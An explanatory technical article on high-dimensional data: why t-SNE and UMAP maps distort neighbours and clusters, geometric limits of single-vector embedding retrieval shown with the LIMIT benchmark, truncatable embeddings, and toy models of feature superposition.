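Σ [ w log(w/v) + (1 − w) log((1 − w)/(1 − v)) ]

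The first term of UMAP's loss function pulls linked points together, and the second pushes unlinked points apart. UMAP saves time by computing the second term for only a random sample of pairs. It mapped 3 million word vectors in about 200 minutes, while a fast version of t-SNE took several days.

McInnes and colleagues argue that UMAP also preserves more of the large-scale arrangement than t-SNE, though they recommend other methods to anyone who mainly wants that. They acknowledge that the map's axes, unlike principal components, have no meaning, and that UMAP can find structure in noise because it assumes that the data lie on some curved surface. When they ran it on random points from a solid cube with k set low, the map showed structure that was not in the data.

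### Why a flat map must lose something

At most three points in a plane can all be the same distance apart, as the corners of an equilateral triangle are. Each extra dimension allows one more, so 100 dimensions can hold 101 equidistant points. Any flat map of those 101 points must show some of these equal distances as unequal. By a packing argument, the largest distance on the map must be at least nine times the smallest.

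A related difficulty, which van der Maaten and Hinton call the crowding problem, affects less artificial data. If points fill a ten-dimensional ball evenly, only one in 1,024 lies within half the radius of the centre, compared with one in four in a flat disc. The plane therefore has far too little room for all the points at a moderate distance. Because qᵢⱼ falls off slowly as distance in the map grows, t-SNE can draw a moderate distance as a much larger one, which opens gaps between clusters.

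The position is much better for anyone who can settle for hundreds or thousands of dimensions instead of two. By the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma of 1984, a linear map can take any n points into k dimensions while changing every pairwise distance by at most a fraction ε, as long as

k ≥ 8 ln n / ε²

The formula does not depend on the original number of dimensions, and a random projection stays within the error limit with high probability. For 10,000 cells and an error of at most 20%, Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, give about 1,842 dimensions. For a million cells, the formula gives only about 2,763. The lemma guarantees only that 1,842 dimensions are enough, although Chari and Pachter present that number as a minimum. A separate lower bound shows that the number of dimensions must grow with log n in the worst case, but it does not give the exact number.

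t-SNE and UMAP don't try to preserve all distances, of course, so one might hope that keeping only the neighbours is cheaper. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, show that in general it isn't. For the overwhelming majority of possible networks of n points, keeping neighbours close and non-neighbours far also takes a number of dimensions that grows with log n. Most possible networks are random tangles, and some orderly ones, such as chains and rings, fit in a few dimensions. But the barrier remains for typical networks with clear clusters, so clustered data are not automatically safe.

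### The elephant in single-cell biology

Single-cell genomics measures the activity of thousands of genes in each of thousands of cells. Researchers usually reduce the data to a few dozen principal components and then draw a t-SNE or UMAP map, coloured by cell type. Chari and Pachter tested how much of the original data these steps preserve.

They listed each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the original data and on the map, then computed the Jaccard distance, which is the fraction of all cells on the two lists that appear on only one. The average was consistently above 0.7. At a distance of 0.7, the lists share about 14 of their 30 neighbours. The maps also changed which cell types were close to each other. When the other types were ranked by their distance from a given type, the ranking on the map had a correlation of at most 0.4 with the ranking in the original data. Reducing the data to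 50 principal components before making the map had already lost many neighbours.

UMAP can distort data even when a perfect two-dimensional map exists. A "Swiss roll", for example, is a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions, so unrolling it gives such a map. UMAP failed to recover the sheet, and at some settings split it into separate pieces.

Chari and Pachter's best-known demonstration used Picasso, an autoencoder that forces cells into any chosen outline while trying to preserve distances. They made a map in the shape of an elephant and measured how well the distances between cell types and the spread within each type correlated with those in the original data. On three datasets, the elephant did about as well as t-SNE and UMAP, or better. They concluded that the shapes on such maps are arbitrary and that the maps are counter-productive even for exploring data.

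Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) reproduced these scores in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room* but rejected the conclusion. Both scores measure how well a map preserves distances, which t-SNE and UMAP are not designed to do, and a two-component PCA plot beat every other map on them. The researchers therefore added measures of neighbourhoods and clusters. On the t-SNE and UMAP maps, over 90% of a cell's ten nearest neighbours were of its own type, compared with under 62% for the elephant and PCA. The t-SNE and UMAP maps also kept over 15% of a cell's original ten neighbours, compared with under 5% for the other two, and separated the cell types much more clearly.

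The two sides mostly disagree about which errors matter. Neither found that the maps preserve individual neighbours well, and in the reply's tests every method kept fewer than 40% of them. A lost neighbour is usually replaced by another cell of the same type. That is harmless to someone who wants to see which types are present, but it could mislead someone tracing how one cell develops into another, because the exact order matters there.

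The results also conflict. Chari and Pachter found that predicting a cell's label from its neighbours worked consistently worse on the map than in higher dimensions, while Lause and colleagues found it worked about as well or better. They used different datasets and numbers of neighbours (50 and 10), which may explain the difference. The reply addresses only the elephant argument, not this conflict.

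Many of the labels came from clustering the same gene data used to make the maps. Chari and Pachter point out that common software gives the same network of neighbours to the clustering program and the mapping program. Agreement between the clusters and the map is therefore weak evidence that either is right. Lause and colleagues addressed part of this problem by simulating cells whose true types they knew. t-SNE and UMAP separated those types, but the elephant-shaped map and PCA did not.

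Both sides accept that the maps distort distances and shouldn't be used for quantitative analysis, but they disagree about whether the maps are useful for forming hypotheses. The evidence favours Lause and colleagues' narrower claim that the maps are less arbitrary than one forced into the shape of an elephant, but it doesn't show that a particular cluster or gap is real.

### Exaggerated clusters

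Lause and colleagues also found that cell types looked much better separated on the maps than in the original data. They see this as an advantage, because distances between high-dimensional vectors are very noisy. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows how far the exaggeration can go.

Bergam and colleagues measure how separated clusters are with the silhouette score. For a point whose average distance is a to the rest of its own cluster and b to the nearest other cluster, the score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b. A score near 1 means a clear cluster, and a score near 0 means hardly any separation. They prove that for any clustered dataset there is an "impostor" dataset that has exactly the same possible t-SNE maps but a score arbitrarily close to 0.

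This follows from the formula for p(j|i). Adding a constant C to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, exp(−C/2σᵢ²), which cancels. Suppose two clusters have distances of 1 within each cluster and 3 between them, for a silhouette score of 0.67. Adding 100 to the squared distances changes the distances to 10.05 and 10.44 and lowers the score to 0.04, but t-SNE computes the same probabilities. The order of the distances also stays the same, so the map can correctly show which points are nearest while badly misrepresenting how much nearer they are.

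Earlier theory supports the opposite inference, from data to map. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, proved that t-SNE pulls the points of a well-separated cluster together. *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* (2018) noted that different clusters might still merge, and gave conditions under which they stay apart. Strong clusters in the data should therefore appear on the map, but the map can also show clearly separated groups when the data has no strong clusters.

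t-SNE also hides outliers. It gives every point some neighbours, even one that is far from everything, which pulls that point towards the others. Bergam and colleagues mapped 5,050 users of a payment system, 50 of them fraudulent. PCA kept most of the fraudulent users apart from the rest, while t-SNE mixed them in.

In another test, the language model RoBERTa turned 2,225 BBC news articles into vectors with 1,024 coordinates, and t-SNE grouped them by topic, such as politics or sport. Adding 220 specially placed "poison" points could halve the original articles' silhouette score, a measure of how well clusters are separated, but adding 1,100 distant outliers left the topic clusters intact. In a simpler test with two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, adding a single point at the centre of the data destroyed the pattern on the map. In so many dimensions, random points lie about 1.4 times as far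 from each other as from their common centre, so the new point became the nearest neighbour of almost all of them.

These were deliberate attacks, and ordinary activations may contain nothing like them. A single poison point changed UMAP's map less, though UMAP also produced nearly the same map for real cells and their impostors. Still, a few unusual vectors can change a map of a network's activations, or be impossible to pick out in it.

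### Reading a map

The distance between two islands on the map is a very poor guide to the distance between the groups in the original data. In the formula for p(j|i), points 5σ away have a weight of about four in a million before normalisation, and at 10σ the weight is practically zero. In both cases t-SNE applies almost no force pulling the groups together, so doubling the real gap may leave the map unchanged.

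The size of an island is also a poor guide to how varied a group is. If you multiply all the distances inside a group that is far from the rest by ten, each σᵢ also grows tenfold, so the probabilities and the island stay the same. If the islands represent topics in a language model, a larger island doesn't necessarily mean that the model represents that topic in more varied ways.

A map can suggest that certain points are neighbours, or that a group of them belongs together. A researcher can confirm this in the original vectors by listing the nearest neighbours and computing the group's silhouette score. Redrawing the map at several settings also helps. Chari and Pachter saw whole cell populations appear in one condition and vanish again when they changed the number of neighbours from 5 to 50. A group that passes both checks is worth investigating, though its meaning still needs separate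 evidence. For this reason, De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) compare the maps to microscopes and telescopes in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*. Their examples include a cluster of retracted papers on a map of scientific abstracts, which anyone could verify by looking up the papers.

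## Search engines that turn each document into one vector

A flat map has too few dimensions to keep most points' neighbours, but a search engine can use vectors with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. In embedding-based retrieval, an encoder network turns each document into one vector in advance. When a user types a query, an encoder turns the query into a vector with the same number of dimensions. The engine scores each document by the dot product of the two vectors, found by multiplying matching coordinates and adding up the results. It then returns the k documents with the highest scores. This method is fast enough to search billions of documents, and it can match a query about "glasses" with a page about "spectacles".

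The encoder has to compress each document before anyone knows what users will ask. Weller and colleagues asked whether, with n documents in d dimensions, every set of k documents can be the top k results for some query. Users can ask for very odd sets, since words like "or" can join unrelated topics. The QUEST dataset, for example, includes a query for novels that are either from 1849 or by George Sand. Its 325,000 documents form about 7 × 10⁹¹ possible sets of 20, and its 3,357 queries test almost none of them.

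### Counting the sets a query can retrieve

Suppose four documents are vectors of length 1 in a plane, so they lie on a circle. The two that score highest for a query are always next to each other, so two of the six possible pairs, those of opposite documents, can never be the top two results. A third dimension makes every pair possible. If the documents are at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, a query that points at the middle of an edge gives the two documents at its ends a score of 0.58 and the other two −0.58.

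Rounding and noise can reverse a narrow lead, which is why the bound in the first section requires a gap of at least 2γ between the retrieved documents and the rest. The number γ is called the margin, and in the tetrahedron it is 0.58. As long as every score is off by less than γ, the right documents stay on top. For every set of k documents to be retrievable, the bound requires

d ≥ log C(n,k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

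where C(n,k) is the number of such sets.

The proof shows that the queries must be far apart, then counts how many fit. Take two different sets, with queries u and w that retrieve them. Some document a belongs only to the first set, and some document b only to the second. Query u scores a above b by at least 2γ, and w scores b above a by at least 2γ. Adding the two inequalities gives

(u − w) · (a − b) ≥ 4γ

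A dot product is at most the product of the two vectors' lengths, and a − b has length at most 2, so u and w must be at least 2γ apart.

Balls of radius γ around the queries don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ around the origin. Volume in d dimensions grows with the d-th power of the radius, so the large ball can hold at most (1 + 1/γ)^d small ones. Each set of k documents has its own ball, which gives the bound.

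For example, a million documents form about 2.8 × 10⁵³ sets of ten, and the natural logarithm of that number is 123.1. With γ = 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider typical of current models, the divisor is log 11 = 2.40, so d must be at least 52. For a billion documents, d must be at least 81. These minimums are far below the sizes in use, since embeddings for web search usually have fewer than 1,000 coordinates and the largest research models have about 4,096. However, the bound doesn't guarantee that 52 dimensions are enough for a million documents.

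### The largest possible margin

If all the document vectors are perpendicular, a good query for any k of them is their sum, scaled to length 1. This query gives each of the k documents a score of 1/√k and every other document a score of 0. *ℝ²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the number of documents, n, is much larger than k, no arrangement of vectors can guarantee a gap much above 1/√k between the scores of the k documents and the rest.

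This makes some of the bounds misleading. The largest possible gap is about 0.32 for sets of ten and 0.1 for sets of 100, so a gap of 0.2 is impossible in any number of dimensions once k exceeds about 25. The first section gave a valid lower bound of 425 dimensions for sets of 100 from a million documents at this gap, but no number of dimensions is enough. The same applies to the 3,296 dimensions that Weller and colleagues list for sets of 1,000, which could be mistaken for proof that today's embeddings have too few dimensions.

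Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) showed in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* that getting close to the best margin for sets of k documents out of n requires on the order of k log(n/k) dimensions, and that this many is enough. For sets of ten, going from a million documents to a billion multiplies this number by only 1.6, so a huge collection doesn't by itself rule out short vectors.

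Bangachev and colleagues start from vectors with the best margin in a very large space and shrink them with the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma. An older version of the argument preserved every document's score for every query, and there are so many queries that this took on the order of k² log n dimensions. Bangachev and colleagues instead project only the documents. They reverse the vectors of the irrelevant documents and prove that a good query exists whenever every weighted average of the resulting vectors is long enough. The projection therefore has to preserve only the lengths of these averages. Because the constants in the proof are large, it shows how the dimension grows but not whether 1,000 coordinates are enough for a particular collection.

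### Five dimensions, without a margin

If relevant documents only have to score higher than irrelevant ones, by any margin, the number of dimensions needed doesn't have to grow with the number of documents. The correct answers can be written as a table with +1 where a document is relevant to a query and −1 where it isn't. The table's sign rank is the smallest number of dimensions in which the dot products of the query and document vectors can have those signs. If no query has more than k relevant documents, the sign rank is at most 2k + 1.

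S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*, give a short proof. Number the documents and give document x the vector (1, x, x², x³, x⁴). Suppose that documents 3 and 7 are relevant to a query. The polynomial

−(x − 2.5)(x − 3.5)(x − 6.5)(x − 7.5)

is positive at 3 and 7 and negative at every other whole number. Its five coefficients, once multiplied out, are the query vector, and the dot product with a document's vector is the value of the polynomial at x. The same method works for any pair, so five coordinates are enough for all pairs from any number of documents.

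This construction needs extreme precision. With 50,000 documents, x⁴ reaches 6 × 10¹⁸. Once the vectors are scaled to length 1, the margin that Bangachev and colleagues can guarantee is below 10⁻²⁰, while an ordinary 32-bit number keeps about seven digits. As with the interleaved digits in the first section, a few coordinates can hold this much information only if they are exact. The first version of Weller and colleagues' paper used sign rank, and the revised version uses the margin instead.

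### Optimising the vectors directly

Weller and colleagues tested what is achievable in practice with an experiment that used no text and no encoder. Each document and each query had a freely adjustable vector, with one query for every pair of documents. They optimised all the vectors directly on the test answers, which no real search engine could do. For each number of dimensions, they added documents until the optimiser could no longer get every pair right. It first failed at 10 documents in 4 dimensions, 47 in 12 dimensions and 626 in 45 dimensions. A cubic curve fits these results closely and, when extended, predicts failure at 4 million documents in 1,024 dimensions and 250 million in 4,096. They concluded that even the largest embeddings cannot represent every combination of documents in a web-scale collection.

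That extrapolation goes from 45 dimensions to 4,096, and the polynomial construction shows that five dimensions are geometrically enough for all pairs. Bangachev and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with two loss functions and up to 240 documents. With InfoNCE, the type of loss that Weller and colleagues used, the required dimension again grew with the number of documents. With a sigmoid loss, it stayed close to five. The sigmoid loss also produced larger margins.

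The version of InfoNCE in the repeat experiment converts a query's scores into shares that add up to 1. It penalises each relevant document for having a small share, even though two documents can't both have a share near 1. Suppose two relevant documents score 0.5 and 0.4, everything else scores below zero, and the loss multiplies scores by 100 before converting them. The ranking is perfect, but the second document's share is only about 0.00005, which gives a penalty of 10. A sigmoid loss compares each document's score separately with a cut-off. If the cut-off is zero, both relevant documents receive almost no penalty.

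Weller and colleagues' own formula adds up the shares of the relevant documents first. This avoids the conflict, but if one relevant document scores far above everything else, the loss is almost zero even when the other relevant document ranks last. Their curve depends heavily on the choice of loss, so it is a poor guide to how many documents a given dimension can handle.

### The LIMIT dataset

Weller and colleagues also built LIMIT, a test for real models. It has 50,000 short profiles of invented people, each listing just under 50 things the person likes, and 1,000 queries of the form "Who likes quokkas?". Exactly two profiles answer each query, and all the answers come from the same 46 profiles. Those 46 form 1,035 possible pairs, so the queries cover nearly all of them. A smaller version of the test contains only those 46 profiles.

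The score is recall, the share of relevant documents that appear among the top results. Recall@100 counts the top 100 results and recall@2 only the top two. Random guessing would score 0.2% in the first column below and 4.3% in the second.

| Method | Recall@100, 50,000 profiles | Recall@2, 46 profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Embedding (one vector) | 4.8% | 19.0% |
| Gemini Embedding (one vector) | 10.0% | 33.7% |
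| GritLM 7B (one vector) | 12.9% | 38.4% |
| Promptriever (one vector) | 18.9% | 54.3% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT (one vector per token) | 54.8% | 83.5% |
| BM25 (keywords) | 93.6% | 97.8% |

None of the six single-vector models tested reached 20% on the full LIMIT dataset or 60% on the small one, although freely optimised vectors can handle 46 documents in 12 dimensions. Qwen3 scored highest of the six on BEIR, a general retrieval benchmark, but second lowest on LIMIT.

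BM25, a formula from the 1990s, scores a document by the query words it contains and gives more weight to rare ones. In effect, it uses a vector with one coordinate per word in the vocabulary, nearly all of them zero. LIMIT suits BM25 well because the query and the profile use the same word. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the 46 profiles with synonyms, BM25's score fell by more than 89% and Qwen3's by 39%. BM25 then did worse than most of the single-vector models.

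Multi-vector models such as GTE-ModernColBERT store a vector for each token. For every token in the query, the engine finds the most similar token in the document, then adds up these similarities. The word "quokkas" in a query can therefore match the same word in a document directly, because that word doesn't share a vector with the other items on the list. At 128 coordinates per token, a LIMIT profile of about 100 tokens needs roughly 12,800 numbers, three times as many as the longest single vectors in the test. Some of the advantage may come from storing more numbers.

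Gemini 2.5 Pro, a long-context language model, answered all 1,000 queries correctly when given them in one prompt with all 46 profiles. The task is evidently easy for a model that can process the query and the profiles together. Processing them together is far too slow for searching a whole collection, so search engines use such models to re-rank a short list of results from a faster method.

### How much of the failure is due to dimension?

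Too few dimensions can't explain why the larger models fail on LIMIT. The dataset uses 1,850 different items, and S and colleagues point out that one coordinate per item is enough. A profile with 48 items then has 1/√48 ≈ 0.14 in each of the matching coordinates and zero elsewhere. A query for quokkas scores 0.14 for everyone who likes quokkas and zero for everyone else. That gap is large enough to separate the two groups, and it is the same for every item, including those no query mentions. Several of the models that failed have 4,096 coordinates, which is enough for this task, although a general-purpose model can't reserve one for quokkas because it has to represent every other subject too.

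Weller and colleagues also trained an encoder on LIMIT's test queries, and it reached a recall@10 of 98.4% with only 32 dimensions. When they trained it instead on similar profiles with different items, the best result was 2.8%. They concluded that unfamiliar data wasn't the only problem. That seems right, but the result isn't evidence that the vectors had too few dimensions either, because the encoder could fit the answers but didn't learn a rule that worked for new items.

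S and colleagues blame the low scores on unfamiliar data and on a mismatch between how the models measure similarity and what LIMIT requires. They trained the smallest Qwen3 embedding model on some of the LIMIT queries and tested it on the rest. Its recall@10 rose from about 1% to 40%. But the training and test queries share the same 46 relevant profiles, so a model that had learned only to rank those profiles first, in random order, would score 22%. The trained model probably did learn to rank them first, since its recall@50 was 100%. On a variant of LIMIT with different items, it found no relevant profiles in the top 100. Training also cut its recall@100 on MS MARCO, a dataset of ordinary searches, from 63% to 38%. A multi-vector model learned LIMIT perfectly and lost only about one point on MS MARCO.

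The newest LIMIT scores, from October 2026, come from testing the document vectors separately from the query encoder. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) kept a model's document vectors fixed and used an optimiser, given the correct answers, to search for the best vector for each query. It found a perfect vector for every LIMIT query, both with Qwen3-Embedding-4B, which has 2,560 dimensions, and with DistilBERT, a small older model with 768. Yet Qwen3's own query encoder had a recall@2 of only 1.5%. After training on 700 of the queries, it got all of those right but scored only 6.8% on the other 300, barely above the 4.3% expected from guessing among the 46 profiles. The multi-vector model scored 99.8% on the same split.

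So the document vectors contain the necessary distinctions, but the query encoder doesn't produce query vectors that use them. Wikum and colleagues don't report the margins of their ideal queries, so some may depend on very small score differences.

A similar gap appeared on 19 other datasets. The ideal queries usually achieved a recall above 95%, while real encoders rarely exceeded 50%, even after training. Part of the gap may come from a shortage of training examples. Each of the 12 datasets in BRIGHT, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning, had between 53 and 135 training queries, which is probably too few for a model to learn a general rule.

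Some rules would be hard to learn even from plenty of examples. Wikum and colleagues built a task where the right documents depend on whether the query contains an odd or even number of words from certain hidden lists, so changing one word can change the answer completely. A small network can represent the perfect query encoder, but any learning algorithm that uses only averages over the training data needs exponentially many averages to do better than guessing. Gradient-based training behaves like such an algorithm under some conditions. However, the task is artificial, and an algorithm that uses individual examples can solve it quickly with linear algebra.

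Dimension still matters in other ways. Promptriever's recall@2 falls from 54% with 46 profiles to 3% with 50,000, because every extra profile is another chance for an irrelevant one to score highly by accident. In S and colleagues' simple model, the probability of such an accident falls exponentially as the vectors get longer, but much more slowly for single vectors than for multi-vector embeddings when documents list many items. The problem also extends beyond lists of hobbies, as adding a million unrelated passages to SciFact, a collection of scientific abstracts, lowered single-vector recall@10 by roughly 20%.

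Large sets of relevant documents are also harder to retrieve. In TREC-COVID, a collection of papers about the coronavirus, each query has nearly 500 relevant documents on average. Even the best queries that Wikum and colleagues' optimiser found reached only 74% recall with Qwen3's vectors and 49% with DistilBERT's shorter ones. The optimiser may have missed better queries, but a shortage of dimensions is a plausible cause of the incomplete recall.

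*Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* (2026) and *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) look for tasks where one vector is not enough. Agarwal and colleagues construct a family of ranking tasks that require exponentially large single vectors but only moderately sized multi-vector embeddings. Given the 2k + 1 result, this can happen only when some queries have an enormous number of relevant documents. On ANDOR, the benchmark that accompanies the proof, single-vector models did poorly and improved only slightly with training.

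### Embeddings that can be cut short

Longer vectors take more space to store and more time to compare. For a billion documents, vectors with 3,072 coordinates of 32 bits each take up 12.3 terabytes, and cutting them to 768 coordinates saves three quarters of that. PCA could shorten them, but the directions with the most variance may not be the ones that separate relevant documents from irrelevant ones.

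Matryoshka embeddings, named after Russian nesting dolls, let the user keep only the start of each vector without encoding the documents again. Aditya Kusupati and colleagues introduced them in 2022. During training, the program computes the loss at several lengths, for instance on the first 256 coordinates, on the first 768 and on the full vector, and minimises the total. The early coordinates contribute to every loss, so training tends to put the most useful distinctions there.

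This makes it possible to trace how accuracy falls as the rate falls, using the same encoder throughout. Weller and colleagues cut Gemini's embeddings, which support truncation, to various lengths and tested them on the 46 profiles:

| Coordinates kept | Recall@2 | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2% | 23.0% |
| 128 | 7.7% | 37.0% |
| 256 | 14.6% | 46.9% |
| 512 | 23.3% | 58.4% |
| 768 | 28.8% | 67.5% |
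| 1,024 | 31.8% | 69.9% |
| 3,072 | 33.7% | 72.4% |

With two coordinates, the model does no better than chance. The first 768 raise recall@2 to about 24 percentage points above chance, and the remaining 2,304 add only 5 more. Storing only the first quarter of the coordinates therefore keeps 85% of the recall. The same cut reduces recall proportionally more on the full dataset, where recall@100 drops from 10.0% to 7.6%.

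These figures show how one encoder performs, not the best that vectors of each length could do, since 12 well-chosen coordinates are enough for this task. A model may also do badly at a length it wasn't trained for. *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval* (2026) instead varies the encoder's output length from below the network's internal width to above it, and fits a formula that predicts retrieval performance from vector length and model size.

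## Small networks that store more features than they have dimensions

A search engine's encoder has to fit everything a document mentions into one vector. The layers of a language model have a similar limit, since texts can have far more features than a layer has coordinates. It is hard to find out how a language model stores its features because nobody has a full list of them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *Toy Models of Superposition* by training very small networks on artificial data whose features they had chosen.

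### The toy model

Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. A feature is zero with some fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. If most features are zero in any one input, the features are sparse. Language is probably like this, since a sentence about quokkas has nothing to do with most other topics. The network compresses the list to m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

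h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction of one feature. The compressed vector h is the sum of the directions of the active features, each multiplied by the feature's value. To read a feature back, the network takes the dot product of h with that feature's direction and adds a constant, the bias b. The ReLU function then replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance.

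If a network stores two features along perpendicular directions, reading one picks up nothing from the other. A space of m dimensions has room for only m perpendicular directions, so a network that stores more than m features must let some directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition. It causes interference, the error that occurs when one active feature shows up in the reading of another.

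In one experiment, the researchers used 20 features and 5 dimensions, with each feature 70% as important as the one before. They also trained a linear version of the network, without the ReLU, which always stored the five most important features and dropped the rest. The ReLU version did the same when the features were nearly always active, but it began to store more than five as the researchers made the features sparser. At first it gave pairs of less important features opposite directions, and later it used more complicated arrangements that included the important features too.

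### Why a linear network gains nothing from overlap

Without the ReLU, the network is linear and its output can vary along at most m directions. If the features are independent and have equal variance and importance, the network therefore loses at least n − m features' worth of variance, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*.

A network with two dimensions and five such features could store two and drop three, which loses the variance of three features. It could instead give each feature a direction of length 1, with the five directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. With the best linear decoder, this loses the same amount. If the decoder only takes dot products with the five directions, the error equals the variance of 7.5 features, which is worse than guessing each feature's average. When some features matter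 more than others, a linear network does best by keeping the m most important ones, much as PCA keeps the directions with the most variance.

The ReLU helps because it can remove interference. Suppose that only one feature of the pentagon is active, with a value of 1. The dot products are then 1 for that feature, 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and −0.81 for each of the two features on the far side. The ReLU turns the negative numbers into zeros, which is correct. A negative bias can remove the two values of 0.31 as well. It also lowers the output for the active feature, but longer directions can compensate for this. If the squared length of each direction is 1.45 and the bias is −0.45, the network's output is exactly right for this input. However, the network then underestimates weaker values, so a feature with a value of 0.5 comes out as 0.28.

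This filtering works less well when several features are active at once, because their interference adds up and they distort each other's recovered values. Sparsity makes such inputs rare. Elhage and colleagues show that as features get sparser, the loss comes to depend almost entirely on inputs with a single active feature, which the ReLU handles best.

They also trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. Over a wide range of sparsity, these networks used about half a dimension per stored feature, because the features had formed opposite pairs. At other levels of sparsity, groups of features formed triangles (two thirds of a dimension per feature), tetrahedra (three quarters) or pentagons (two fifths). The researchers found these shapes almost too elegant to be true and suspected that they were partly a quirk of the toy model. That seems likely, because Shi and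 colleagues report that networks with a different loss function tend to form one large overlapping group instead of small shapes, and that networks with correlated features can form clusters and cycles.

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest example of superposition needs only a single number. In Shi and colleagues' version, two independent features each equal 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Their directions are 1 and −1, so the network stores only the difference between them:

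h = f₁ − f₂

A ReLU decoder estimates the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). If only the first feature is active, h is 1 and the decoder returns 1 and 0. If only the second is active, h is −1 and it returns 0 and 1. If neither is active, it returns two zeros. All three answers are right. The decoder fails only when both features are active, because they cancel out and it reports that both are absent. That happens with probability p². Each feature has a variance of p(1 − p), so the share of the variance that the decoder explains is

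R² = 1 − p² / (p(1 − p)) = 1 − p / (1 − p)

This comes to 89% when p is 0.1 and 99% when p is 0.01. As the features get sparser, recovery approaches perfection.

The best linear decoder explains only half the variance, however sparse the features are. The covariance of f₁ with h is p(1 − p), and the variance of h is twice that, so the squared correlation between f₁ and h is ½. When p is 0.1, the best linear estimate of the first feature is 0.1 + h/2. This gives 0.6 instead of 1 when only the first feature is active, and −0.4 instead of 0 when only the second is. A steeper slope would move the first estimate closer to 1 but the second further from 0.

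The alternative to sharing is to store one feature perfectly and always guess the average for the other. When p is 0.1, this gives a total squared error of 0.09, compared with 0.02 for sharing with a ReLU decoder. Sharing has the lower error whenever p is below a third.

With p at 0.1, the two features together have 0.94 bits of entropy and h retains 0.86 bits, so only about 8% of the information is lost. Someone who tested h with a linear decoder might conclude that half of the content was gone. The number of features that fit into a dimension therefore depends on the decoder. If a feature counts as stored only when the decoder explains at least 80% of its variance, this one dimension stores two features for a ReLU decoder and none for a linear one.

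Elhage and colleagues trained real networks on a similar task while varying the sparsity and the importance of the second feature. Each network either dropped one feature or stored both in opposite directions. The boundaries between these outcomes were sharp, so a small change in the data could move a network from one to another.

### Decoders that search for a sparse answer

Engineers studied the same problem long before anyone applied it to neural networks. Compressed sensing is the theory of recovering a sparse signal from fewer measurements than it has entries. In the toy model, the features are the signal and the coordinates of h are the measurements. Many lists of feature values could produce the same h, but few of them are sparse. Basis pursuit, a standard decoder, picks the list with the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to have few nonzero entries.

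For example, suppose a plane holds three features whose directions have length 1 and are at 120° to each other, and whose values are never negative. The table compares three decoders. The first takes the dot product of h with each direction, the second applies a ReLU to those dot products, and the third searches the lists of non-negative feature values that would produce h for the one with the smallest sum.

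| True values | Dot products | With ReLU | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The linear decoder gets none of the three cases right. The ReLU decoder gets the case with one active feature right, and the search decoder also gets the case with two. All of them fail when the three features are equally active, because the feature directions then sum to zero and h is the same as when no feature is active. No decoder can distinguish two inputs that have the same h, however much computation it uses.

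The same differences appear in the widths from the first section for inputs with at most k active features, which were roughly k² for a linear decoder but only k log(n/k) for an unrestricted one. Basis pursuit achieves the smaller width and recovers every value exactly if the feature directions are suitable, as randomly chosen directions usually are. Spreading the directions as far apart as possible doesn't guarantee that they are suitable, since the three directions in the plane are spread this way and still cancel out.

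With 10,000 features and 50 of them active, k log(n/k) is about 265 and k² is 2,500. Both formulas leave out constant factors, so these numbers are a rough guide. A ReLU decoder needs a width somewhere between the two. There is no general formula for that width, because the decoder's success depends on which values the features take and how often they occur together.

### From partial to full representation

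Those widths are for decoders that must handle every possible combination of k features. A trained network only has to do well on average, and it can drop some features. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, studied when that happens in large versions of the toy model. All features were equally important and equally likely to be active, and the active ones took random values between 0 and 2. The main experiment used 10,000 features, with an average of E = 50 active per input, and varied the width m.

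In narrow networks, the features split into two groups, although nothing in the data distinguished one feature from another. Some features had directions of substantial length, while the directions of the rest had shrunk almost to nothing, so the network had in effect dropped them. The dropped group got smaller as the width increased and disappeared at a critical width. In every wider network, all 10,000 features had directions of nearly the same length. Guo and colleagues call the two states partial and full representation. Both involve superposition, because even the narrow networks stored more features than they had dimensions.

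The transition comes from a competition between two errors. Dropping a feature costs an average squared error of about

(4/3) · E/n

at any width. Storing it causes interference, which in a wide network costs about

(2/3) · (E²/mn) · ln(n/E)

With 50 active features out of 10,000, dropping a feature costs about 0.0067, while storing it in a network of width 1,000 costs about 0.0009. The cost of storing falls as the network gets wider. It becomes comparable to the cost of dropping when the width is of the order

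m* ~ E log(n/E)

which is about 265 in this example, again up to a constant factor. Networks trained with different values of E had their transitions where the theory predicted.

Well below the critical width, most of the error comes from dropped features, so the loss is proportional to the number of active features and hardly depends on the width. Well above it, the error comes from interference. Doubling the number of active features then nearly quadruples the loss, and doubling the width halves it.

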